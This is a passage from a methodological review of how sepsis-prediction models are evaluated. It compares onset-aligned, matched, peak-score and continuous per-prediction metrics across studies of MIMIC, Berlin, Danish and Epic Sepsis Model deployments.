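| Sepsis | Raised an alarm 0 to 48 hours before onset | True positive |
| Sepsis | Raised an alarm more than 48 hours before onset | False positive |
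| Sepsis | Raised no alarm, or only after onset | False negative |
| No sepsis | Raised an alarm at any time | False positive |
| No sepsis | Never raised an alarm | True negative |

They repeated this for many thresholds and plotted the number of false alarms per true alarm against sensitivity. The new model gave fewer false alarms than NEWS at every level of sensitivity, so its advantage did not depend on aligning patients by onset. They published this comparison only as a graph and included no other models, which makes it hard to tell how much accuracy either method lost compared with the matched test.

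These rules count a false alarm at any point in a control's stay, including the hours that the matched test left out. However, they still give one result per stay. A control who sets off 30 alarms counts the same as one who sets off one, so the graph understates how often nurses would have to respond. The 48-hour limit is also generous compared with the six- and 12-hour horizons in most of the work described so far.

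### What an onset-aligned result can establish

The case for onset-aligned tests is that they serve a different purpose, which is to show how long before onset the record contains a sign of sepsis. Moor and colleagues value horizon tests for this reason, and Do and colleagues consider them useful for comparing how far ahead different models can predict. Sherman and colleagues reject outcome-based sampling for evaluation but accept that models trained on such samples can help uncover relationships between patient data and outcomes. Onset-aligned tests are also efficient when events are rare, because every case contributes to the result.

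The choice of controls affects how to interpret an AUROC measured before onset. If the controls are about to go home, a high AUROC six hours before onset may only show that sepsis patients were ill at the time. If the controls are matched by time since admission, a high AUROC is better evidence of a signal that precedes sepsis. If a model cannot separate cases from matched controls 12 hours before onset, running it every hour will not produce a useful signal that early.

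The same AUROC would hold on a ward if the score distributions there matched those in the test. The scores at T − h would have to look like those from all of the last h hours before onset, and the scores at T* − h like those from all the negative hours, including the early hours of future cases. Clinically, a future case would have to look like any other patient until h hours before onset, then change abruptly and stay that way. If the patient deteriorates gradually instead, the model will raise some alarms too early, and staff cannot tell these from the alarms that come at the right time.

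The requirement is looser if staff only want to know whether the patient will develop sepsis during the stay. An alarm 20 hours ahead is then correct, so the early hours of future cases no longer count as negatives. The remaining condition is that cases differ from controls by about the same amount throughout the period the model scores. Fixed characteristics such as age or genes meet this condition automatically. But as Yuan and colleagues note, a risk based only on such features does not change as the event approaches, so staff cannot use it to decide when to act.

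Researchers can also change the sampling so that the result depends less on how the disease develops. Yuan and colleagues suggest looking back from the event by a random interval instead of a fixed one. This covers the path to disease evenly if the longest interval plus the observation window exceeds the time patients take to go from healthy to ill. Researchers can instead take several time windows from each case and weight them by how common they are. With either method, they must use only inputs that exist at the prediction time and calculate the positive predictive value from the ward's own ratio of positive to negative hours.

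Sepsis patients may look different from other patients days before onset. Do and colleagues extended their horizons to 100 hours as a negative control, since a good result so far ahead would suggest that the model was detecting something other than sepsis. On the Berlin data, the AUROC fell towards chance at long horizons. On MIMIC-IV, where they had trained the model, it stayed elevated, which they interpret as a possible sign that the model had learned general markers of poor health or patterns specific to that hospital. Such a model separates future cases from controls days in advance, so a good result six hours before onset does not mean that its alarms will come at that time.

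## What happens when a model trained on onset-aligned data must score continuously?

Selecting hours by counting back from onset affects what a model learns as well as how it is tested. If developers select both training and test hours this way, the test does not show how the model will perform on a ward, where it must score many hours unlike any it has seen. Researchers can measure the effect by varying the training and test examples separately. The main experiments of this kind date from 2018 and 2021. They used simple classifiers or early neural networks, so their absolute accuracy is out of date. Their comparisons between designs still matter, because a newer algorithm trained on the same hours would face the same mismatch.

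### Death and low potassium

Sherman and colleagues used MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston database with 58,976 intensive-care admissions. They trained linear classifiers to predict death in hospital and, separately, a potassium level below 3.5 mmol/L within the next 12 hours. They chose potassium because hospitals test it so often that a good prediction could avoid many unnecessary tests. Each example summarised the previous 12 hours of the record in 1,222 variables. They repeated every experiment on 100 random splits of the admissions and never put the same admission in both the training and test sets.

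The potassium task gives the cleanest comparison. In the event-based design, the model made a prediction 12 hours before each potassium test. In the admission-based design, it made one every 12 hours, starting 12 hours after admission, whether or not a test followed.

| Training examples | Test examples | AUROC for low potassium |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours before each potassium test | 12 hours before each potassium test | 0.897 |
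| 12 hours before each potassium test | Every 12 hours from admission | 0.740 |
| Every 12 hours from admission | Every 12 hours from admission | 0.829 |

The first two rows show the same training design, whose performance fell by 0.157 when the model had to score at regular intervals. Part of this drop reflects a harder test, since even the model trained for regular scoring reached only 0.829, which is 0.068 below the event-based figure. The other 0.089 comes from training on hours aligned to onset instead of hours spaced regularly. Prevalence does not explain the drop, since the share of positives was similar, at 10.7% in the event-based examples and 9.1% in the admission-based ones.

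These two parts of the loss harm a hospital differently. An inflated figure leads it to expect more accuracy than the model will deliver. Training on the wrong hours gives it a worse model than the same records could have produced, and publishing a more realistic figure does not fix that.

The exact potassium figures need some caution because Sherman and colleagues used the most recent earlier result as the label when there was no result at the target time. If a patient had no new test in the 12 hours, that result may already have been among the model's inputs. Only the admission-trained model could learn that the last known value was often the label, which may explain part of its lead.

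The AUROC of 0.897 is also hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. The AUROC was only 0.738 when the researchers made a prediction as staff ordered each test, using everything known by then. They suggest that this task is hard because clinicians order tests when they expect a change. But the event-based design uses almost the same tests and predicts from data 12 hours older, so its task should be harder still. Something besides the choice of hours may have raised its AUROC.

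The mortality figures come from several designs. The highest, 0.963, is for a model that made one prediction per stay, 24 hours before death or discharge, and was tested on the same kind of example. Its accuracy was significantly lower when the researchers tested it 12 hours after admission instead. The researchers used peak-score evaluation for models that made a new prediction every day, which scored 0.882 with admission-based training and 0.831 with event-based training. The difference between 0.963 and 0.831 therefore reflects changes in the number of predictions and the scoring rule as well as the test hours, and is not the loss in performance of a single model.

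The daily models also show that event-based training can hurt performance even when it does not inflate test results. The event-trained version made predictions at 24-hour steps back from the end of the stay to the beginning, so it learned from the whole stay, while the single-prediction model had seen only the easy examples near the end. The inflation disappeared, as the daily model did no better on the event-based test than on the admission-based one. However, it was still 0.05 worse than the admission-trained model on the more realistic admission-based test. The paper does not explain why. One possibility is that the event-trained model had no examples from the last 24 hours of the stay, when many patients who die would get their highest scores.

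Aligning training data to admission is not enough if the examples all come from one point in the stay. A mortality model trained only on predictions at hour 12 had an AUROC of 0.821 when scoring repeatedly, compared with 0.882 for the model trained on repeated predictions. Many established intensive-care scores have a similar limitation. APACHE III, for example, uses data from a set point early in the stay, so its accuracy at that point is weak evidence of its accuracy on day six.

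Repeated predictions create a different imbalance in training, because a patient who stays for 40 days supplies far more examples than one who stays for four. When the researchers drew six examples at random from each stay, with replacement, the AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.900. They chose six because the median stay was 6.9 days and the first prediction came only after 12 hours. The test counted each patient once, which suited a model trained with equal weight on each stay, so the gain might be smaller in a test that counts every score.

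### Childbirth as an extreme case

Yuan and colleagues chose childbirth, an outcome whose signs develop in a well-known way. They took US insurance claims from 2015 for 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and for 30,000 who did not, matched by age and postal code. Their models used one month of diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions to predict which women would give birth that year.

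In the onset-aligned version, this was the month of records three months before the birth, or before an artificial date for the controls. At that point every woman in the case group was about six months pregnant. In the realistic version, the model used the records from January for everyone, as a doctor making predictions at the start of the year would have to do. The researchers tried three combinations:

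| Training records | Test records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the birth | Three months before the birth | Highest AUROC |
| Three months before the birth | January | Lowest AUROC |
| January | January | Intermediate AUROC |

Half of the women were cases in every combination, so a change in prevalence cannot explain the ordering. The sharp drop in the second row came largely from missed cases. A woman who gives birth in November is not yet pregnant in January, and her records at that point contain little that could predict the birth. The model had learned to identify future mothers by signs of pregnancy, so it confidently classified her as a control. Models trained on January records appropriately gave less certain scores to women who would give birth between October and December.

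The researchers ran all three combinations with a recurrent neural network, which processes the records as a sequence, and with logistic regression, a much simpler method. The neural network did better when training and testing both counted back from the birth, but logistic regression did better when the same models had to work from January records. A plausible explanation, which the experiment did not test directly, is that a flexible model can fit the details of a sixth month of pregnancy more closely, and this helps only if every case is in that month. A developer who compared the two on the onset-aligned task would have chosen the one that did worse in realistic use. Yuan and colleagues conclude that no improvement in algorithms can compensate for training data that misrepresent the patients a model will be used on.

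Pregnancy begins at a definite moment, whereas many patients with sepsis deteriorate gradually, so the childbirth result is a poor guide to the size of the problem in hospitals. In the same paper, Yuan and colleagues used a simulation to show how much the size depends on the path to disease. They started from an international study that measured lipoprotein(a), a blood protein, in patients who had just had a heart attack, and simulated what the study would have found if it had measured the patients at random points on the way from health to the attack. When the protein rose gradually, its association with heart attacks shrank to between 17% and 64% of the published size, depending on the assumed path. When the protein jumped to its final level at the start of the path, the association hardly changed. Measurements taken only at the event don't show which of these paths the patients took, so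 researchers cannot use them to correct the study's result.

### Five algorithms on Danish wards

Lauritsen and colleagues compared four sampling designs on their Danish admissions, training and testing five algorithms under each. They tested each model only under the design it was trained on. The results therefore show how the choice of design changes the difficulty of the task and the ranking of the algorithms, but not how much performance an onset-trained model would lose on a ward.

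The table compares the 12-hour fixed-horizon design, which used random onsets for the controls, with the sliding-window design, in which the model predicted every six hours whether sepsis would begin within the next 12 hours. Extra trees and random forest average the results of many decision trees. LightGBM and XGBoost build trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

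| Algorithm | AUROC, fixed horizon | AUROC, sliding window | AUPRC, fixed horizon | AUPRC, sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 0.906 | 0.566 | 0.466 | 0.006 |
| Random forest | 0.860 | 0.612 | 0.449 | 0.007 |
| LightGBM | 0.815 | 0.624 | 0.317 | 0.004 |
| XGBoost | 0.777 | 0.756 | 0.292 | 0.007 |
| Logistic regression | 0.752 | 0.703 | 0.239 | 0.004 |

The best AUROC fell from 0.906 for extra trees under the fixed-horizon design to 0.756 for XGBoost under regular scoring. Extra trees dropped from first place to last, with an AUROC not far above chance. XGBoost lost only 0.021 and rose from fourth place to first, and logistic regression rose from last to second. A team that used the fixed-horizon results to choose an algorithm for regular scoring would have picked extra trees, whose AUROC was 0.19 lower than XGBoost's in that setting. The team would have had no warning,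 because calibration was also best under the fixed-horizon design.

The collapse in AUPRC from 0.466 to 0.007 looks far worse than the fall in AUROC, but most of it comes from prevalence. With 15 negatives per positive in the fixed-horizon design and 750 in the sliding-window design, random guessing would give about 0.06 and 0.0013. Suppose the model's scores for positives and negatives keep the same distributions and only the number of negatives rises, by a factor of 50. A precision of p then becomes

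p / [p + 50 × (1 − p)]

For extra trees, p = 0.466 gives 0.017. The AUPRC averages precision over the whole curve, and because this function is convex, the average after the change in prevalence would be at least 0.017. The observed AUPRC was 0.006, so the extra negatives explain most of the fall, but a roughly threefold loss is left for the harder task or poorer learning to explain. For XGBoost, the same calculation turns 0.292 into about 0.008, and the observed figure was 0.007. Prevalence alone can explain almost all of that fall, which fits XGBoost's nearly stable AUROC.

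Prevalence can still affect the AUROC indirectly, through training. With 750 negatives per positive, an algorithm may learn little about the positives. Across the four designs, the AUROC of extra trees rose as the imbalance shrank, from 0.566 at 1:750 to 0.593 at 1:483, 0.719 at 1:244 and 0.906 at 1:15. But the designs also differed in when the model made its predictions, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes. To separate them, researchers would have to train on one ratio and test on another while keeping the prediction times the same.

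In the design at 1:244, the model made a prediction whenever staff carried out an early-warning assessment, and the best AUPRC was 0.192, from random forest. Having fewer negatives would by itself have raised random forest's sliding-window AUPRC from 0.007 to no more than about 0.02, so predicting at these times made the task much easier. Vital signs were almost complete at assessments, whereas more than a third were missing in the sliding windows. The timing may also reflect how worried staff were, since they decided how often to assess each patient. This design is usable on a ward because the model can run whenever a nurse enters an assessment.

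Lauritsen and colleagues calculated how much each measurement contributed to the XGBoost models' predictions. In the fixed-horizon model, higher oxygen saturation went with a higher predicted risk of sepsis, which is clinically wrong. The models from the other three designs did not share this pattern, and the researchers suggest that the sampling may have introduced it. The fixed-horizon model's AUROC was 0.777, slightly higher than the sliding-window model's, so the AUROC did not reveal the error.

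### Matched and undersampled training sets

Onset matching makes an onset-aligned test fairer, but it is less clear whether developers should also match the patients they train on. *Case-Control Matching Erodes Feature Discriminability*, a 2025 preprint revised in 2026, addresses this question. The first version, *Case-Control Matching Erodes Feature Discriminability for AI-driven Sepsis Prediction in ICUs*, used 29,698 intensive-care stays from Bern, 63,425 from MIMIC-IV and 123,413 from eICU. Sepsis occurred in 4.6% to 6.3% of stays, depending on the dataset.

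The researchers built several training sets from each dataset. One kept the original mix of patients. For the undersampled sets, they discarded controls until there were ten, five or two per case. For the matched sets, they used the same ratios but chose controls by absolute onset matching, with or without also matching on demographic variables. They tested all the models on the original, unmatched patients.

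Models trained on the original mix had AUROCs of up to 0.82. Models trained on undersampled data exceeded 0.90, while those trained on matched data fell below 0.50 and so ranked patients no better than chance. The revised version, *Case-Control Matching Erodes Feature Discriminability for Machine Learning-Based Sepsis Prediction in ICUs*, reports that AUROCs after matching were frequently around 0.50, with the same pattern for all its algorithms, from logistic regression to neural networks. It attributes the drop in performance to the loss of informative differences between patients with and without sepsis. In the original data, 35 to 43 variables differed significantly between the two groups, compared with 24 to 29 after the strictest matching.

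Some loss of accuracy is expected, because absolute matching removes the relationship between sepsis and time in intensive care, so the model cannot learn it and apply it to unmatched patients. But the fall to chance is surprising, because dozens of variables still differed between the groups after matching.

The gain from undersampling is even harder to explain. Discarding controls adds no information, yet the AUPRC rose from at most 4.2 times chance to more than 41 times chance. One would expect a jump this large if some test patients were also in the training set. Until another group reproduces these results, they are weak evidence for undersampling. They do suggest that a matched training set can produce a poor model for unmatched patients.

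This is consistent with Moor and colleagues' advice to match controls when comparing horizon tests. The 2025 version of the preprint itself recommends absolute matching as a benchmark to guard against inflated figures.

Some newer benchmarks vary the time between prediction and event but still balance patients with and without the event. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (2025) takes one prediction time from each stay and labels it positive if the event occurs within a set number of hours. It selects these times so that both groups have been in hospital for similar periods, to keep models from learning that a long record means a healthy patient. This selection still requires knowing the outcome, and one score per stay cannot show how a model would behave over a whole admission.

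Other developers now score at regular intervals from the start. *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models* (2026) tests large models trained on continuous bedside signals and uses sliding prediction times for six of its eight tasks. The sepsis task labels a prediction positive if onset occurs one to six hours later, and it excludes patients who have already met the Sepsis-3 criteria. The other two tasks time their predictions to match clinical practice. One predicts daily whether a patient is ready to come off the ventilator, and the other makes a prediction at each recorded fluid treatment.

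### Accuracy as the record grows

A model that scores continuously must work with a few hours of data on the first day and weeks of data later. Researchers can test this by calculating accuracy separately for each point in the stay. Two companion studies from University Hospitals Leuven did so for bloodstream infections caused by central lines, which are catheters placed in a large vein. They covered 30,862 periods of catheter use, 970 of which led to an infection, and predicted every day whether an infection would occur within the next seven days.

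The random forests in *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) had an AUROC of 0.74 on the day the catheter period began. The AUROC rose to 0.77 on day five and then declined. The regression models in the companion paper of the same title (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025) also did best on day five, with AUROCs between 0.741 and 0.747.

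New test results and treatments probably explain the early rise. The later decline may have more to do with which patients are left. The average catheter period lasted 7.3 days, and only 872 of the 30,862 periods lasted beyond day 30. Because patients who recover quickly have gone home, those who remain are likely to be more alike than the group that started, which makes them harder for the model to rank. There are also fewer of them to learn from. Gao and colleagues found that separate models for each day did worst late in the stay, when few patients remained at risk.

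Giving a model a longer stretch of recent data is different from testing it later in the stay. *Actionwave* (2026), a benchmark for bedside signals such as arterial pressure, varied only the length of the input. On its MIMIC-III tasks, extending the input from ten minutes to an hour raised the average AUROC from 0.606 to 0.609. AUROC rose from 0.575 to 0.593 for predicting the need for more breathing support, but stayed near 0.517 for mortality. This small average gain does not conflict with the Leuven results, because an hour of signals does not contain the new laboratory results and treatment decisions that accumulate over five days.

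The increase can look much steeper when progress is measured by the number of recorded events. In *From Data Lifting to Continuous Risk Estimation*, Ardimento, Bernardi and colleagues (2026) predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care, updating the prediction after each event in the record. The table gives their results for logistic regression.

| Events recorded so far | Patients left in the test | AUROC |
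|---|---|---|
| 1 | 896 | 0.642 |
| 5 | 894 | 0.658 |
| 10 | 879 | 0.716 |
| 20 | 799 | 0.772 |
| 30 | 658 | 0.826 |
| 40 | 493 | 0.931 |
| 50 | 349 | 0.942 |

Ardimento and colleagues interpret the rise as a signal that emerges gradually during care. But the last row covers only 349 of the original 896 patients, and those with 50 recorded events may be easier to classify than the rest. A patient who ever enters intensive care is also labeled positive throughout the stay, and Ardimento and colleagues do not say that the records stop at the transfer to intensive care. If the records continue, some of the later predictions use data from after the transfer they are supposed to predict, which could account for much of the jump between 30 and 40 events.

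The overall AUROC in the same study was 0.906, higher than at any of the listed points up to 30 events. This overall figure counts every prediction, so patients with long records contribute far more to it than those with short ones. A hospital that wanted a warning within the first ten events would get an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.72.

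## How much do the figures change when the same model is scored in a different way?

When researchers score one finished model in several ways, any difference in the results must come from the hours, patients and labels they counted. Do and colleagues scored a research model in several ways on stored records from Boston and Berlin. Three other studies evaluated a commercial product, version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, both per hospital stay and per prediction, using scores it had produced live in US hospitals.

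### One model in Boston and Berlin

The research model was a temporal convolutional network, a neural network for time series that uses only past hours for each score. Every hour, it estimated the risk that sepsis would begin within the next six hours. Do and colleagues averaged the results of ten versions, each trained on a different random split of 67,056 stays in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database. They tested the versions on Boston stays left out of training and then, without retraining, on 40,132 stays from eight intensive-care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin.

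The table shows each AUROC when controls had no artificial onset, and how much it changed when the researchers gave each control an onset matched to a case.

| Method | Boston, unmatched | Change with matching, Boston | Berlin, unmatched | Change with matching, Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, six-hour horizon | 0.84 | −0.06 | 0.67 | Very small |
| Fixed-horizon, six hours | Slightly above 0.84 | −0.14 | 0.61 | Very small |
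| Peak-score, whole stay | Below 0.84 | +0.04 | About 0.67 | +0.08 |

Real-time scoring sometimes gives the higher figure. In Berlin, continuous evaluation gave 0.67 and the fixed-horizon test gave 0.61. In Boston, the unmatched fixed-horizon test gave a slightly higher figure than continuous evaluation, but matching lowered it to just over 0.70, compared with about 0.78 for continuous evaluation with matching. The highest Berlin figure, about 0.75, came from peak-score evaluation with matched controls.

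The prediction horizon widens the range further. One hour before onset, the Boston AUROC was 0.92 in the fixed-horizon test and 0.87 under continuous evaluation. Peak-score evaluation also reached 0.92 when it used only the last six hours. A developer could therefore truthfully report 0.92, 0.84 or about 0.70 for the same model at the same hospital. That range is wider than the 0.17 drop in continuous AUROC between Boston and Berlin.

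At most horizons other than six hours, leaving the Berlin controls unmatched raised the fixed-horizon AUROC, as it had in Boston.

The choice of test can also change which model looks best. The neural network beat logistic regression in every comparison in the table except the unmatched fixed-horizon test in Berlin. A hospital that relied on that test would have picked logistic regression, even though the neural network did better under continuous evaluation. Do and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other types of neural network and found the same general effects of the scoring method.

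### Why matching raises one figure and lowers another

Matching changes which of a control's hours count, and the effect depends on how the method uses them. In Boston, the median control stayed 1.7 days, or about 41 hours, so an unmatched six-hour test would score that patient at hour 35, shortly before discharge. Half of the sepsis patients had left intensive care within about 19 hours, so their sepsis began before then. Matching moves the control's score back to the first part of the stay, when the patient is usually less stable. The AUROC drops by 0.14 because that one score represents the whole stay.

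Continuous evaluation already includes the control's harder early hours, and matching leaves them unchanged. Matching removes the hours after the artificial onset, including the easy ones near discharge, so the AUROC falls by only 0.06.

Peak-score evaluation loses the same late hours, but here the loss helps the model, because a longer record gives a control more chances of a high score. Suppose every hour carries an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in n hours is

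1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance that a patient will set off an alarm is 17% for a stay of 19 hours and 34% for one of 41 hours, even when the patient who stays longer is no sicker.

The effect on the AUROC is easiest to see with a useless model that produces a random number every hour. If a case has n scores before onset and a control has m, the highest of all n + m numbers is equally likely to be any of them. The probability that it belongs to the case is

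n / (n + m)

A useless model should have an AUROC of 0.5, and it does when the case and the control have equal numbers of hours. With 19 hours for the case and 41 for the control, its AUROC is 0.32. Real scores change slowly from one hour to the next, so a long stay contains fewer independent scores than this calculation assumes. In Boston, matching raised the peak-score AUROC by 0.04.

The 0.08 rise in peak-score AUROC after matching in Berlin is harder to explain. Do and colleagues attribute such rises to controls' longer stays, but the median Berlin control stayed 1.0 day, half as long as the median sepsis patient. Their explanation could still be right if sepsis began early in the patients' stays, because the search for a case's peak score stops at onset. For example, if onset came at hour 12 of a two-day stay, a control who stayed one day would supply twice as many scores as the sepsis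 patient.

The effect of matching reverses again when the peak score covers only a fixed number of hours. The researchers excluded patients whose stays were shorter than this horizon, so every remaining patient supplied the same number of scores, and controls with long stays had no extra chances of a high score. In Boston, matching then lowered the AUROC, as it did for the other methods. Do and colleagues consider peak-score evaluation useful if testers match the lengths of stay and look only at a clinically meaningful period, such as the last 12 hours before onset.

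### The loss of accuracy in a new hospital

Under continuous evaluation without matching, the AUROC fell from 0.84 in Boston to 0.67 in Berlin. With the threshold set to reach 80% sensitivity in each place, the model would have raised 0.25 alarms per hour in Boston and 0.55 in Berlin for patients who never developed sepsis.

About a third of this apparent loss comes from the scoring. With matched controls, the gap between the two hospitals was 0.11 instead of 0.17. Without matching, the late hours of control stays made the Boston test easier but hardly affected the Berlin figure.

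The remaining gap is only slightly larger than in earlier work. The Berlin paper cites a previous study, by some of the same researchers, that tested models trained on MIMIC-IV on other databases. The AUROC fell by 0.07 in a Swiss database, by 0.09 in one from Amsterdam and by 0.10 in eICU, which covers many US hospitals. MIMIC-IV is also from the US, so a drop this large can evidently occur within one country.

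Different definitions of sepsis may explain some of the drop in AUROC. The Berlin database had no culture results, so the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics. Only 74% of the sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, had antibiotics for that long, so the other 26% would not have counted under the Berlin rule. The higher prevalence of sepsis in Berlin cannot explain the drop, because AUROC does not depend on prevalence.

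The controls differed too, with 38% in Berlin receiving vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure, compared with 12% in Boston. Patients who need these drugs are seriously ill whether or not they have sepsis, so the Berlin controls were probably harder to tell apart from the cases. Hospitals also vary in how often they run laboratory tests and how quickly staff record results. The model's inputs included markers for missing values, so it could have learned patterns specific to how Boston tested patients and recorded results.

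The study was not designed to separate these causes. Do and colleagues suggest adjusting the model to local data or retraining it altogether. Neither step would make figures from different scoring methods comparable.

### The Epic model per stay and per score

Wong and colleagues analysed 227,091 encounters (emergency department visits or hospital stays) at four US health systems after version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model went live there. Of these encounters, 3.3% met the sepsis criteria. The model combines many decision trees, and each health system had fine-tuned it on its own past patients. It outperformed version 1 at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alarm threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis encounters before onset.

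The results were tallied both per encounter and per score. In the per-score analysis shown here, an alarm counted as correct only if sepsis began within four hours.

| Health system | AUROC per encounter | AUROC per score | Positive predictive value per encounter | Positive predictive value per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
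| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

All of these figures come from live scores, but the counting method changes them a great deal. The AUROC falls by 0.03 to 0.07, which might seem minor. The positive predictive value falls by a factor of about six at Emory and about 16 in Oregon. Staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alarms, depending on the site, to find one patient whose sepsis began within four hours.

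The encounter-level positive predictive value is the chance that a patient who sets off at least one alarm will go on to develop sepsis during the stay. It suits a hospital that wants to put patients on a watchlist. The prediction-level value is the chance that sepsis will begin within four hours of a particular high score, which is what a nurse needs to know when an alarm goes off.

Much of the difference comes from the four-hour limit. When Wong and colleagues counted a high score as correct if sepsis began at any later point in the stay, the positive predictive value per score rose to 0.13 in Michigan and 0.26 in Oregon, the same as per encounter. At MetroHealth it was 0.24, slightly higher than per encounter. At Emory it was 0.14, the only value still well below the encounter-level figure. With a 12-hour limit, the values were 0.03 to 0.05.

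Extending the horizon had the opposite effect on the AUROC, which fell to between 0.72 and 0.83 when sepsis at any later time counted. This happened because scores from days before onset then counted as positive cases, and many of those scores were low. Since the horizon affects both measures, a figure calculated per score is hard to interpret unless its horizon is given.

Sensitivity also depends on whether it is calculated per encounter or per score. The thresholds flagged 60% of sepsis encounters but only 25% to 44% of the individual scores in the four hours before onset.

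Long stays can dominate a prediction-level result when every score counts equally. In Michigan, a quarter of patients had 19 scores or fewer and a quarter had 299 or more, so a patient at the upper cutoff would have almost 16 times as much influence as one at the lower. The continuous AUROC from Do and colleagues corrects for this, so it describes a randomly chosen patient at a random time. Without the correction, it would describe a randomly chosen score, which is more likely to come from a patient with a long stay.

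Repeated scores also make a result look more certain than it is. *Development of an enhanced scoring system to predict ICU readmission*, a study of patients moved from intensive care to a ward, notes that the usual AUROC treats repeated measurements from one patient as independent. But a score calculated 15 minutes after the last one often adds almost no information, so a thousand scores from ten patients are much weaker evidence than one score from each of a thousand patients.

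### Patients left out of the test

The Epic figures leave out some patients with sepsis. The developer recommends ignoring the model's scores in the first hour after arrival if no complete blood count is available yet, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count, because these patients had no usable score.

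This exclusion removed 9.8% of sepsis encounters at Emory, 15.4% in Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% in Michigan. Counting these patients as missed lowers the sensitivity from 60% to about 54%, 51%, 48% and 42%, respectively. The lower figures estimate the share of all a hospital's sepsis cases that the model would catch. The 60% figure is a fairer measure of the model's ability to predict, since no model can give much warning of sepsis that is present almost on arrival. But the exclusion rate also depends on how fast a hospital can draw and process blood, so the model may be catching quite different shares of cases at sites that all report 60%.

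### Why the sites differed

The same product reached 60% sensitivity at a score threshold of 14 in Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more of its sepsis patients.

Wong and colleagues think the model detects sepsis that begins in the community better than sepsis that develops in hospital. Sepsis began in the emergency department in 71.5% of cases at Emory and 60.3% at MetroHealth, where the AUROCs were highest. The shares were 44.2% at the Oregon site and 38.9% at the Michigan site, which are both large referral centres with more complicated patients.

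The mix of patients without sepsis probably matters as well. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version of the same Epic model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, without showing staff the scores. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUROC fell from 0.89 per encounter to 0.84 per score with an eight-hour horizon, a drop similar to those at the other four health systems.

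More than two-thirds of these encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and 0.3% of those patients met the sepsis criteria. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, about 10% did, and the encounter-level AUROC was only 0.75. The overall AUROC is higher partly because the model gets credit for ranking a patient admitted with sepsis above someone who came in with a minor complaint. The same effect probably raised the figures at Emory and MetroHealth, where the median encounter lasted about five hours, compared with 0.9 days in Michigan and 1.25 days in Oregon.

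The AUROC per score was also lower in settings with sicker patients, falling from 0.90 in the emergency department to 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues explain that many intensive-care patients already have abnormal measurements or failing organs, so the model has less to distinguish them by. The overall figure would therefore mislead a hospital that wants the model for its intensive-care unit.

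A higher AUROC does not guarantee more reliable alarms. Of the four systems studied by Wong and colleagues, MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its positive predictive value per encounter was 0.20, compared with 0.26 in Oregon. After the exclusions, only 1.8% of MetroHealth's encounters involved sepsis, compared with 6.4% in Oregon, so even with a low false-alarm rate, false alarms outnumbered correct ones.

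Changing the definition of sepsis also changes the result, even when the model's scores stay the same. Besides Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues used SEP-1, the definition behind US hospital quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event, a surveillance definition.

| Definition | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC per encounter | AUPRC per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
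| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The developers trained the model on Sepsis-3, but it ranked patients best under SEP-1. The AUPRC was higher for Sepsis-3, but mainly because more encounters met that definition. It was about 13 times higher than chance for SEP-1 and eight times higher for Sepsis-3.

### A larger gap at Tufts

The biggest difference between per-patient and per-score results comes from a study of three hospitals near Boston. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 emergency and inpatient encounters in the Tufts Medicine system, 3.3% of them with sepsis. They used the general version of the Epic model, without local training, and hid its scores from staff. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per score. At an alarm threshold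 of 25, there were six false alarms for each true alarm when counted per patient and 24 when counted per score.

The drop of 0.24 is more than three times the largest drop that Wong and colleagues found with a four-hour or 12-hour horizon, probably partly because of how it was calculated. For every hour from the second hour after admission, Tuttle and colleagues took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They calculated an AUROC for each hour and averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

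The hour-by-hour calculation compares patients only with others who have been in hospital for the same length of time. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within the first 12 hours, and high scores were also most common just after arrival. If testers pool the scores from all hours, the model gets credit for giving higher scores early in the stay. The hour-by-hour calculation removes that credit. It measures, for example, how well the model picks out which patients at hour 20 will develop sepsis, which is closer to the choice facing staff who cannot check everyone.

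For the patient-level AUROC, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score from the last eight hours before onset for sepsis patients, but the highest from the whole encounter for the others. They argue that this inflates the AUROC, partly because patients without sepsis stayed a median of only 4.7 hours and so had little time to trigger a false alarm. The Boston intensive-care data had the opposite imbalance, since controls there had more hours.

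The random-number calculation gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. When a case with a full eight hours of scores is compared with a control who stays for the median time, a useless model would have an AUROC of 8 / (8 + 4.7), or 0.63. But a quarter of controls stayed more than 30.4 hours, and against a control who stayed 30.4 hours the same model would get 0.21. Differences in length of stay therefore inflate the result for many pairs of patients and deflate it for others, and the overall effect depends on the full distribution of stays.

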